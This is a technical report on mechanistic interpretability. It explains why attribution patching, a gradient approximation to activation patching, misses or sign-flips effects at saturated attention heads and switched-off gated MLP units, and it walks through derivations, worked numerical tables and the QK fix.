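# Errors of attribution patching at saturated attention and gated MLP units

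## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Attribution patching estimates which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a particular output. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. The exact method, activation patching, replaces a part's value with the one it takes on a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model, and measures how far the output moves. This is slow because each part needs its own rerun. Attribution patching instead estimates the change in output by multiplying the change in the part's value by a gradient (the slope of the output with respect to that value). A single calculation supplies the gradients for every part of the model.

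A slope describes a function only near one point. If the output is flat there but steep further away, the estimate is near zero even for a component whose replacement would change the answer. Components that suppress something are particularly prone to this error. An effective suppressor holds some other quantity close to zero, and the functions inside a language model tend to be flat where their output is close to zero, so a small change to the suppressor has no effect, while removing it would have a large one. Researchers still use the method because the exact one takes too much compute for large models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it as a standard tool whose reliability "remains poorly understood".

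### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, attention heads and MLP units take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a matrix turn the vector at the last position into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

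An attention head moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, up to a scaling constant, gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and another matrix converts this average into an update to the residual stream at $i$.

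An MLP layer works on each position separately. In the older design a unit takes one weighted sum of the residual stream $x$ and passes it through an activation function $f$, so that its value is $h = f(x \cdot w)$. Common choices of $f$ are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and GELU, a smooth relative of it. The layer then adds $h$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. A gated MLP unit takes two weighted sums and multiplies them, with the activation function on only one:

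$$h = f(x \cdot w)\,(x \cdot v)$$

The factor $f(x \cdot w)$ is the gate. When it is near zero, so is the unit's value, unless the second factor is very large. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several gated layers with ungated ones of equal size and compute and found that the gated ones predicted missing text better, but did not explain why. One of them, SwiGLU, has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026). Any error specific to gated units is therefore relevant to a large share of the models that interpretability researchers can inspect.

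### Replacing one activation

An activation is any intermediate value in these computations, such as a query, a head's output, or the value of an MLP unit. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, describes the procedure as using two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to logits.

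*AtP*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, uses this prompt among others: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Jessica". A second prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so no name repeats and Michael could be the recipient. Activation patching compares the two prompts in three forward passes. The first runs the Ashley prompt and saves its activations. The second runs the Michael prompt and records a metric, a single number computed from the output. Here it is the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". The third runs the Michael prompt again, but overwrites one activation with the saved one and recomputes everything that depends on it. If the metric falls sharply, the activation carried information about who had already appeared in the sentence. Activations at positions before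 the changed name are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect.

The run that supplies the replacement is the source run, and the run that receives it is the base run. In symbols, with $M$ for the metric and $n$ for the activation of one component, the exact effect is

$$\Delta(n) = M(\text{base run with } n \leftarrow n_{\text{source}}) - M(\text{base run})$$

The name puzzle is an instance of indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this task in detail in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averages 3.56. Attention heads do most of the computation for this task. For a case in which MLP units matter more, Kramár and colleagues pair "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "City: Beijing,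 Country:" and look at the prediction of "Spain".

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts. In the Barcelona pair, it will not find the components that register that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. The effect it measures is also exact only for the particular replacement made. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of two components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Patching one of them in a run that gives the right answer has no effect, because the other is still there. Activation patching misses such components even when the effect is computed without approximation.

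### The cost, and the way around it

Each exact effect needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count every MLP unit at every token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. This is the product of 80 layers, 32,768 units per layer and 1,024 positions, using the model dimensions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, that many forward passes would take about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Training the whole model took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$. A full sweep over one pair of prompts would therefore take about two-thirds as many operations as training, or fewer if the layers below the patch were not recomputed.

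Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of 2023 about work begun at Anthropic the year before, proposed treating the metric as a linear function of each activation. The estimate, AtP for short, is the change in the activation times the gradient of the metric, taken in the base run:

$$\hat{\Delta}(n) = (n_{\text{source}} - n_{\text{base}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\right|_{\text{base}}$$

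For a vector, such as a head's output, the dot means multiplying element by element and adding the products. The first factor needs two forward passes, one per prompt, to get $n_{\text{source}}$ and $n_{\text{base}}$ for every component. The second needs one backward pass. Backpropagation, which is also used to train these models, starts from a single output number and works back towards the input. At each layer, it computes the derivative of that number with respect to each value, using the derivatives from the layer after it. Since the metric is a single number, one backward pass gives its slope with respect to billions of activations, whereas a patched forward pass measures the effect of only one changed activation.

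Nanda calculated how much compute AtP saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. AtP takes about as much compute as four forward passes (counting a backward pass as two), which is 30,000 times less.

Because the approximation is linear, its estimates can also be added. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. Exact effects do not add up this way because components interact. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching either of two interchangeable components alone has no effect, but patching both breaks the answer.

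### Direction and sign

Researchers disagree on which prompt should be the base. Nanda takes the gradient on what is usually called the corrupted run, the one without the right behaviour, and patches in activations from the clean run. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run and patch in activations from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that Nanda's direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while Kramár's tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The direction also matters for AtP because the slope at one end of the patch may be very different from the slope at the other, so a component with an estimate of zero in one direction can get a large estimate in the other. The neutral terms "base run" and "source run" make clear which run the gradient is taken on.

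Signs need a convention too. Let the base prompt be the one on which the behaviour occurs, and let $M$ be higher the more strongly the model favours the right answer. A component that helps then has a negative $\Delta$, since the metric drops when its activation goes. A component has an inhibitory effect if its actual activation lowers the metric, so that removing it raises the metric and $\Delta$ is positive. (With the prompts the other way round, both signs reverse.) A sign flip is a case in which $\hat{\Delta}$ and $\Delta$ have opposite signs. Some invented numbers:

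| Exact effect | Estimate | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.8 | A helpful component with a good estimate |
| −2.0 | 0.0 | A false negative |
| +1.5 | 0.0 | A false negative that hides an inhibitory effect |
| +1.5 | −0.6 | A sign flip: an inhibitory component looks helpful |

Inhibitory components exist in real models. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head), that attend to the correct name and lower its logit. When the researchers replaced what these heads send directly to the output with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names, the logit difference rose substantially. They named the two heads Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

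Whether a component is inhibitory in this sense always depends on the metric. The same circuit contains S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. They suppress attention, but the right answer depends on them, so their effect on the logit difference is negative and they count as helpful. If the metric were the logit of the repeated name alone, we would expect them to count as inhibitory.

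Kramár and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the right answer as their metric, which reverses every sign, and then report absolute values. Their results are therefore good evidence on which components AtP misses, but provide little evidence on the direction of an effect.

### What Nanda claimed, and why a miss is the worse error

Nanda presented attribution patching as an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique", to be followed by more rigorous tests. In GPT-2 small on the name task, the estimates tracked the exact effects well for small activations: head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream at a position and for the first MLP layer, which in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings.

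The poor result for the residual stream was surprising near the last layer, where little computation remains and a linear estimate should be nearly perfect. Nanda attributes it to the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed length. A small change along the stream's own direction alters only its length, and the rescaling undoes that, so the gradient in that direction is zero. This strongly affects patches of the entire stream but has little effect on patches of a single head's output, which is a small addition, usually at a wide angle to the rest of the stream.

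All of this was based on one small model and one task, and Nanda called the project incomplete. The write-up also contains guesses that the method would fail on circuits that rely heavily on MLP layers, and on attention weights that start very close to zero or one (saturation). A more hopeful argument was that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

Nanda also held that false negatives matter far more than false positives, which follows from how researchers use the estimates. Kramár and colleagues sort all components by the absolute size of their estimates, then run exact activation patching from the top of the list down, a step they call verification. If an unimportant component has a large estimate by mistake, one forward pass is enough to correct the error. But an important component with an estimate of zero is at the bottom of the list, perhaps two billion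 places down, and finding it would take the exhaustive sweep that the method was meant to avoid.

Verification, which spends the budget of exact measurements on the largest estimates, is still the method to beat. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) call it "a strong baseline" in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, but point out that a large effect need not mean a large error, so some of the measurements go to estimates that were already good.

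A sign flip is less dangerous than a false negative if the wrong estimate is large and the ranking ignores signs, because the component is still selected for exact measurement, which corrects the estimate. But Nanda mentions ranking by the top positive estimates as an alternative to ranking by absolute value, and that rule excludes inhibitory components even when their estimates are perfect. Omitting them can also make a circuit, a subset of components said to produce a behaviour, look more complete than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of the model's performance when it contains only half of the helpful components and none of the ones that work against them.

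## Why saturated attention hides large effects

Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, and the softmax that produces those weights is nearly flat when one key holds almost all of the weight. The gradient for the query and the keys is then close to zero, even if a patch would move all of the weight to another token. Values do not have this problem because a head's output is a weighted sum of them. With the weights fixed, the output changes in exact proportion to the change in any one value, so errors can only arise later in the model.

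### The slope of the softmax

Take a single query and drop its index, so that $s_j$ is the score of key $j$ and $a_j$ its weight. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

Raising a key's score increases its own attention weight at a rate equal to that weight times one minus that weight. It reduces every other key's weight at a rate equal to the product of the two keys' weights. If one weight is close to one and the rest are close to zero, each of these products contains a factor close to zero.

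*Echo* (2026), which proposes a replacement for softmax attention, contains the same derivation for a head's whole output $o$. With $S$ for the matrix of the derivatives above, $K$ and $V$ for the matrices of keys and values, and $d$ for the number of dimensions of the query $q$, the result is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, V^\top S K$$

From right to left, $K$ turns a change in the query into changes in the scores, $S$ turns those into changes in the weights, and $V^\top$ turns those into a change in the output. The norm of $S$ is at most $2(1-m)$, where $m$ is the largest weight. Large keys and values can make up for some of the loss, but as $m$ approaches one the whole gradient goes to zero. (It can also vanish when the weights are well spread, if the attended values are alike, a separate problem that comes up in tests on whole circuits.)

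The formula becomes simpler if only one key changes. The scores of the other keys then stay fixed, and so does $Z$, the sum of their exponentials. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax becomes a sigmoid. The weight $p$ of the changed key is

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+Z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = s - \log Z$$

Here $u$ is the key's score advantage over all the other keys combined. The slope, $p(1-p)$, peaks at 0.25 when $u = 0$, where the key holds half of the weight. Far from zero in either direction, the slope falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each further unit.

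AtP takes this slope from the base run and multiplies it by the change in the score. The table below shows an illustrative calculation, not measurements from a model.

| Advantage in base run | Advantage in source run | Exact change of weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 0 | 6 | +0.498 | +1.500 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

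In the first row, the patch reduces the key's attention weight from 99.8% to 11.9%, and the estimate of this change is 45 times too small. When the two runs are swapped, the estimate uses the slope at an advantage of −2 and gives a change of 0.84, close to the actual 0.88. When the advantage starts at zero, where the slope is steepest, the estimate is three times too large and implies a final weight of 2.0, although no weight can exceed 1.

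The size and direction of the error therefore depend on which run is the base. Verification corrects the overestimates, but an underestimate by a factor of 45 can keep an important key from being verified.

### Saturated runs and saturated prompts

Swapping the runs does not help in the last row of the table, where the key's attention weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so the estimate is only about 3% of the true change in either direction.

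Whether saturation hides a head's effect depends on the prompts. In Nanda's version of the name task, John and Mary go to a store, and then John gives something away in one prompt and Mary does so in the other. Each prompt repeats one name, so a head that attends to the unrepeated name attends to "Mary" in the first prompt and "John" in the second. If it puts nearly all of its weight on one name in both runs, neither gradient is informative. In the prompt that Kramár and colleagues use as the source, no name repeats, so the same head would probably divide its weight between the two names and have a large gradient. This suggests that a gradient taken on the run without a repeated name is suitable for their pair, though it may overestimate effects, and that neither run gives a suitable gradient for Nanda's pair.

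The two directions are harder to compare in a full model than in a lone softmax, where reversing the direction only flips the sign of the exact effect. In a full model, all the other activations also differ between the runs, so swapping the runs changes both the effect that AtP is meant to approximate and the quality of the approximation.

Attention scores can easily differ by enough to saturate the softmax. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that the top key among $n$ holds at least $1-\delta$ of the weight once its score exceeds every other score by $\log\frac{n-1}{\delta}$. For 99% of the weight, the required gap is 6.8 with ten keys and 11.5 with a thousand. The transformer's designers already had to address saturation because small gradients also slow training. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) explains that large dot products saturate the softmax, and that dividing the scores by the square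 root of the number of dimensions is meant to prevent this. But the division doesn't cap the scores, because the matrices that produce the queries and keys can grow during training. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) proves that the derivatives of the softmax become exponentially small as the gaps between the scores grow.

Concentrated attention is not always saturated, however. If two tokens hold half of the weight each and a thousand others hold none, a small change in the scores still moves a lot of weight between the two. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives an exact measure of this. Suppose every score may shift up or down by the same small amount. The largest total movement of weight, per unit of shift, is

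$$\theta = 4\max_{G} P(G)\,(1-P(G))$$

where $G$ ranges over all groups of keys and $P(G)$ is the group's total weight. The two-token case gives the maximum, $\theta = 1$. If a single key holds $1-\kappa$ of the weight, with $\kappa$ at most one half, then $\theta = 4\kappa(1-\kappa)$, which comes to about 0.01 at an advantage of 6.

Emadi also measured attention in three training runs of GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters. The average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but a lower bound on $\theta$ stayed near one for at least half of the sampled queries at every layer and checkpoint examined. Only a minority of queries had one dominant key and a much lower sensitivity. These runs covered early training, so a finished model could have more saturated queries. The average also includes every head and token, whereas researchers studying a behaviour mostly look at heads that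 attend mainly to one token, whose queries are more likely to be in the saturated minority.

Saturation is harmless at the first token of a prompt, which can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always one, so the gradient for its query and the exact effect of patching that query are both zero.

### How far a suppressed weight has to rise

Attention weights close to zero matter most for inhibition. Suppose a component keeps a head from attending to a token, and a patch removes this suppression. The token's score rises, but the base-run gradient is proportional to the token's tiny weight in that run.

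If an attention weight is $a$, raising its score by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of that weight, $a/(1-a)$, by $e^\delta$. The weight therefore reaches one half when the score rises by $\log\frac{1-a}{a}$, which is nearly $\log(1/a)$ for small $a$. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for a margin $t$, a rise of at least $\log(1/a) + t$ brings the weight to at least $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and a rise of at most $\log(1/a) - t$ leaves it at or below a value close to $\sigma(-t)$.

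For a weight of 0.001, $\log(1/a)$ is 6.9. An illustrative calculation for four patches that raise its score by different amounts:

| Rise in score | New weight | Exact change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.010 |

The estimate grows linearly, while the weight stays low at first and then climbs steeply around a rise of 7. Between a rise of 3 and a rise of 10, the estimate roughly triples, but the exact change grows fiftyfold. AtP therefore understates all four effects, as well as how much more important the last patch is than the second.

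Stronger suppression makes this worse. With a base weight of one in a million, the slope is a thousand times smaller than at 0.001, but the score increase needed to reach a weight of one half only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. So a very small gradient is poor evidence that the patch has a small effect. The gradient mostly reflects how well the suppression works in the base run, while the effect of removing the suppression depends much more on the size of the score change.

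Tanyel and Ayvaz derived the result while studying methods that learn which part of a model's internal state to copy from one run to another. They ask why copying a part often changes the output more than copying the whole, and attention is part of their answer. Copying the whole state may raise a head's score for a position by less than $\log(1/a)$, which leaves the attention to that position low, while copying only a well-chosen direction within the state raises the score by more. Their result is approximate for these patches because the residual stream is normalised before it becomes a key. Patching the key itself avoids that step, so the score is exactly linear in the key and the formula for the new weight is exact.

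### When the estimate has the wrong sign

Saturation shrinks an estimate. Whether it can also reverse it depends on how many scores the patch changes.

Consider one query and a patch that changes the score of one key, $t$. The other keys keep their weights in the same proportions to each other, so their values contribute a fixed average, $\bar v$. The head's output is

$$o = p\,v_t + (1-p)\,\bar v$$

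As $p$ changes, the output moves along the straight line between $\bar v$ and $v_t$. It moves toward $v_t$ as the score rises and toward $\bar v$ as it falls. If everything after the head is linear, the exact effect is $\Delta p$ times a constant, and the estimate is $p(1-p)\,\Delta s$ times the same constant. $\Delta p$ and $\Delta s$ have the same sign, so the effect and the estimate do too.

This argument covers one query, but every later position in the prompt has a query that uses the same key. The estimate for a key adds up one term per query, and saturation shrinks some terms more than others. In an invented example with two queries, a key patch lowers the first advantage from 6 to −2 and raises the second from 0 to 0.4, and one unit of attention weight adds one unit to the metric for either query. The exact effect is −0.88 + 0.10 = −0.78. The estimate is −0.02 + 0.10 = +0.08, which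 has the wrong sign even though both of its terms have the right one.

A query patch can reverse the sign within a single softmax, because it changes every score at once. Let a head attend to three tokens with values 0, 1 and −1, and let the metric equal the head's output. (These numbers are again an illustration.) The patch changes the scores from (6, 2, 0) to (6, 4, 7):

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Output |
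|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Weight before | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | +0.016 |
| Weight after | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.705 | −0.670 |

The exact change is −0.69. For the estimate, the derivative of the output with respect to score $j$ is $a_j(v_j - o)$, so the sum is

$$0.0179 \times 0.984 \times 2 \;-\; 0.0024 \times 1.016 \times 7 \;=\; 0.035 - 0.017 \;=\; +0.02$$

The second token starts with seven times the weight of the third, so its rise of 2 contributes more to the estimate than the third token's rise of 7, even though the third token ends up with 70% of the attention. This could not happen with only two tokens, because the weights would depend on a single difference between scores and the one-key argument would apply.

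Under a metric that favours the right answer, the query in this example counts as helpful, because its actual value keeps attention away from a token that lowers the metric. AtP instead estimates a slight inhibitory effect. If the second and third values are swapped, the query is inhibitory and AtP estimates a slight helpful effect. In both cases the estimate is tiny and has the wrong sign, so ranking by absolute size would not select the query for exact measurement.

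### The QK fix

Kramár and colleagues' QK fix recomputes the attention weights exactly for a patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the weights onward, so it does not approximate the softmax. Let $g_{ij} = \partial M/\partial a_{ij}$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight from position $i$ to position $j$, which the backward pass of ordinary AtP already computes. Saturation in the head itself does not make $g_{ij}$ small, because the softmax comes before the weight.

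For queries, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save its queries.
2. Run the base prompt, save its keys and attention weights, and take the gradient $g_{ij}$.
3. Combine each source query with the base run's keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights $a^{\text{patch}}_{ij}$.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \left(a^{\text{patch}}_{ij} - a_{ij}\right) g_{ij}$$

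Each query affects only the attention weights at its own position, so patching the query at one position does not change the weights at any other. One attention computation with all the source queries and all the base keys therefore gives the patched weights for every query in the head.

In the example with three tokens, the attention weights change by −0.720, +0.017 and +0.703. The gradients with respect to these weights are the token values 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives −0.69, which is the exact effect.

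Keys are harder, because each key affects the weights at its own position and at every later one. The direct method replaces one key at a time and recomputes all the weights of every query that uses it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, this takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head, or about a billion for 1,024 tokens.

The sigmoid formula makes most of this work unnecessary. Patching key $t$ changes only one score for each query, by an amount $\Delta s_{it}$. The new weight on the key follows from the old one:

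$$a'_{it} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{a_{it}}{1-a_{it}} + \Delta s_{it}\right)$$

All the other weights of query $i$ then shrink or grow by one common factor. The effect on the metric depends only on how $g_{it}$ compares with the weighted average $\bar g_i = \sum_j a_{ij} g_{ij}$, which is the same for every key and needs computing just once per query. Adding up over the queries gives

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{QK}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \ge t} \frac{a'_{it} - a_{it}}{1 - a_{it}}\,\left(g_{it} - \bar g_i\right)$$

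This takes on the order of $T^2$ operations, about a million for 1,024 tokens. Ordinary AtP is the same formula with $a_{it}(1-a_{it})\,\Delta s_{it}$ in place of $a'_{it} - a_{it}$. The correction for keys therefore replaces movement along the sigmoid's tangent with the actual movement along the sigmoid. Dividing by $1-a_{it}$ can cause numerical problems when the weight is close to one, where the correction is most needed, so the published algorithm works with logarithms of the weights and odds.

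Correcting the queries takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass, and correcting the keys takes no more than that. A forward pass also includes the MLP layers, so correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. Nanda counts ordinary AtP as about four forward passes, which puts the corrected version below six. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the correction recovered many of the queries and keys that AtP had missed.

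### What the fix leaves linear

The QK fix would be exact if everything after the attention weights were linear. With the values fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the weights, and the head's output matrix is linear too. But the change then passes through the softmaxes, activation functions and normalisation steps of later layers, which the fix still approximates by their slopes in the base run. Little remains after a head in the last layer besides that layer's MLP and the final normalisation, whereas nearly the whole model remains after a head in an early layer. The metric also matters, because a logit difference is linear in the logits, while the log-probability that Kramár and colleagues use adds another nonlinear function.

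The fix also corrects only the estimates for queries and keys. In the name task, for example, the S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from the repeated name by changing those heads' queries. When a researcher patches the output of an S-Inhibition Head, the estimate still uses the slope of the later softmax and has all the errors described above. The QK fix would correct the estimate for the later head's query but leave the one for the S-Inhibition Head unchanged.

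Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that addresses this. It treats each connection between an earlier component and a later query or key as something to patch separately, works out how the earlier component changes the later scores, and then recomputes the later softmax. They calculated how much computation this would take but did not measure its accuracy. Ordinary attribution for such a connection is a dot product between two vectors. The extension needs more multiplications, by a factor of about half the prompt's length in tokens, or 50 for a prompt of 100 tokens. For long prompts, which in GPT-2 small means above roughly 140 tokens, multiplying in a different order takes less computation, and the factor rises only slowly from about 70.

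Even this would miss the joint effect of changing a key and a value. An earlier component often changes both at the same position, and the head's output contains the product of weight and value. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.01, all values are 0, and the patch raises the token's weight to 0.9 and its value to 1. The output rises by 0.9. The connection through the key contributes nothing, because all the old values are 0. The connection through the value contributes 0.01, because it uses the old weight. Each number is correct for a patch of that connection alone, but their sum is 90 times smaller than the component's effect.

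Zhang and Wang conclude that most of AtP's error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, so local corrections such as the QK fix are incomplete. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' finding that saturated attention causes many of the misses among queries and keys. The softmax is the next step after a query, but a head's output reaches its nearest softmax in a later layer, which counts as part of the downstream network. Softmax saturation can therefore cause both results.

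An experiment by Tanyel and Ayvaz gives a rough idea of how much of a typical effect passes through later attention weights. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, they copied the whole residual stream at one position and layer from another run, then repeated the patch with all later attention weights frozen at their base values. Summed over 18,221 combinations of task, position and layer, the frozen version kept 0.90 of the effect. Changes in attention therefore accounted for about a tenth of the total, which would limit the error that saturated heads in later layers can add to an average estimate. However, positive and negative contributions can cancel in such a sum, and an average over many tasks is weak evidence about components that mainly redirect attention.

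## Why switched-off MLP units hide or reverse effects

MLP units also have a flat region. A unit whose input is well below zero is off, and a small rise in its input leaves it off, although a large rise would switch it on. AtP extrapolates from the effect of a small change, so it can miss the effect of a large one. In most current models, the activation function also has a negative slope over part of the flat region, which can give the estimate the wrong sign.

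### Three activation functions and their slopes

Write $z$ for a unit's input, the weighted sum $x \cdot w$. The three common activation functions are

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. SiLU, or Swish, supplies the gate in SwiGLU layers. GELU does so in GeGLU layers, which Google's Gemma models use. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the slopes are

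$$\text{ReLU}'(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < 0 \\ 1 & z > 0 \end{cases}, \qquad \text{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\bigl[1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\bigr]$$

ReLU's slope is exactly zero at every negative input, so AtP estimates zero effect for any patch to the input of a unit that is off, even if the patch switches the unit fully on.

GELU and SiLU are close to their input $z$ when it is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative, but in between they dip below zero. GELU reaches its minimum of −0.170 at an input of about −0.75, and SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 at about −1.28. To the left of the minimum, the slope is negative, so raising the input lowers the output. The slope there is shallow, at its steepest about −0.13 for GELU and −0.10 for SiLU.

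The table below, calculated for this report, shows two patches that switch a unit on. In the first, both smooth functions rise by exactly 2, because $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$ and the sigmoid has the same property.

| Function | Slope at −2 | Exact change, −2 to 2 | Estimate | Slope at −4 | Exact change, −4 to 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.085 | 2.00 | −0.34 | −0.0005 | 1.95 | −0.003 |
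| SiLU | −0.091 | 2.00 | −0.36 | −0.053 | 1.83 | −0.32 |

If the rest of the model is linear, attribution patching gets the sign wrong for every patch that moves a unit's input from the left of the minimum to above zero. The unit's output goes from negative to positive, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall. With attention, a sign flip needed a patch that changed several scores or several queries, while here a change to one unit's input is enough.

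SiLU gives estimates with the wrong sign over a wider range of negative inputs than GELU does. At an input of −4, GELU is practically flat, like ReLU, so the estimated effect is close to zero. SiLU still has more than half the slope it has at −2, so the estimate keeps its wrong sign and most of its size.

### Gated units

For a gated unit with SiLU, let $g = x \cdot w$ be the input of the gate and $u = x \cdot v$ the linear factor, so that $h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$. The partial derivatives are

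$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = \text{SiLU}'(g)\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = \text{SiLU}(g)$$

A gated unit outputs $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, so its derivative is $\text{SiLU}'(g)\,u$ with respect to $g$ and $\text{SiLU}(g)$ with respect to $u$. When the gate is off, the second is close to zero, and so is the first unless $u$ is very large. At $g = -6$, $\text{SiLU}'(g)$ is −0.012 and $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is −0.015. The gradient then misses both the effect of opening the gate and the effect a change in $u$ would have if the gate were open.

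Almost any patch upstream changes both factors. Let $G = \text{SiLU}(g)$ be the gate's value in the base run, and $\Delta G$ and $\Delta u$ the changes that the patch makes. The exact change in the unit and the linear estimate are

$$\Delta h = u\,\Delta G + G\,\Delta u + \Delta G\,\Delta u$$

$$\hat{\Delta} h = u\,\text{SiLU}'(g)\,\Delta g + G\,\Delta u$$

The estimate uses a linear approximation of the change in the gate and omits the product $\Delta G\,\Delta u$. This product is often the largest part of the actual change, because it contains the new content that passes through the newly opened gate. The same kind of error occurs in attention when an upstream component changes both a key and a value at the same position.

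In an invented case, a patch moves $g$ from −4 to 3 and $u$ from 0.5 to 4. The gate's value goes from −0.07 to 2.86. The three exact terms are

$$1.46 \;-\; 0.25 \;+\; 10.25 \;=\; 11.47$$

and the estimate is $-0.18 - 0.25 = -0.44$ (after rounding). Recomputing the activation function exactly, as the QK fix does for the softmax, would replace the −0.18 with 1.46. The estimate would then be 1.21, which has the right sign but is still only a tenth of the effect.

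In a gated unit, the estimate can have the wrong sign even without the dip. If a ReLU gate is already on and the patch raises $g$ from 0.5 to 3 while lowering $u$ from 1 to −1, the unit's value falls from 0.5 to −3, a change of −3.5. The estimated change is $2.5 - 1 = +1.5$, because the estimate multiplies the increase in $g$ by the old, positive $u$.

Products can also make estimates too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold the sigmoid part of SiLU fixed, which turns the unit into a product of two linear factors. They show that multiplying the unit's input by its gradient gives $2h$, twice the unit's value, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. A path's score therefore doubles at every gated layer it crosses. They correct this by halving the gradient at each multiplication. The same rule is used in relevance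 patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) propose in *RelP* as a replacement for AtP. Halving corrects the double counting when the gate is on, but when the gate is off, it halves an estimate that was already too small.

### How much closed gates matter

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token in ten gated models, so gates are usually off. But they count a gate as closed whenever its input is zero or below, which includes inputs just under zero, where the slope is close to a half and AtP does reasonably well. The share of gates with inputs low enough to have a negative slope must be smaller.

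Their experiments also give evidence on whether the dip is deep enough to matter. When one layer of a language model adds a vector to the residual stream, the next layer partly cancels it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much the presence of the previous layer's contribution in an MLP layer's input reduces what the MLP writes in that contribution's direction. The reduction was 0.336 of the contribution's size in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.497 in Llama-3.2-1B. When they set every closed gate in that MLP to exactly zero, the reductions became −0.010 and −0.032.

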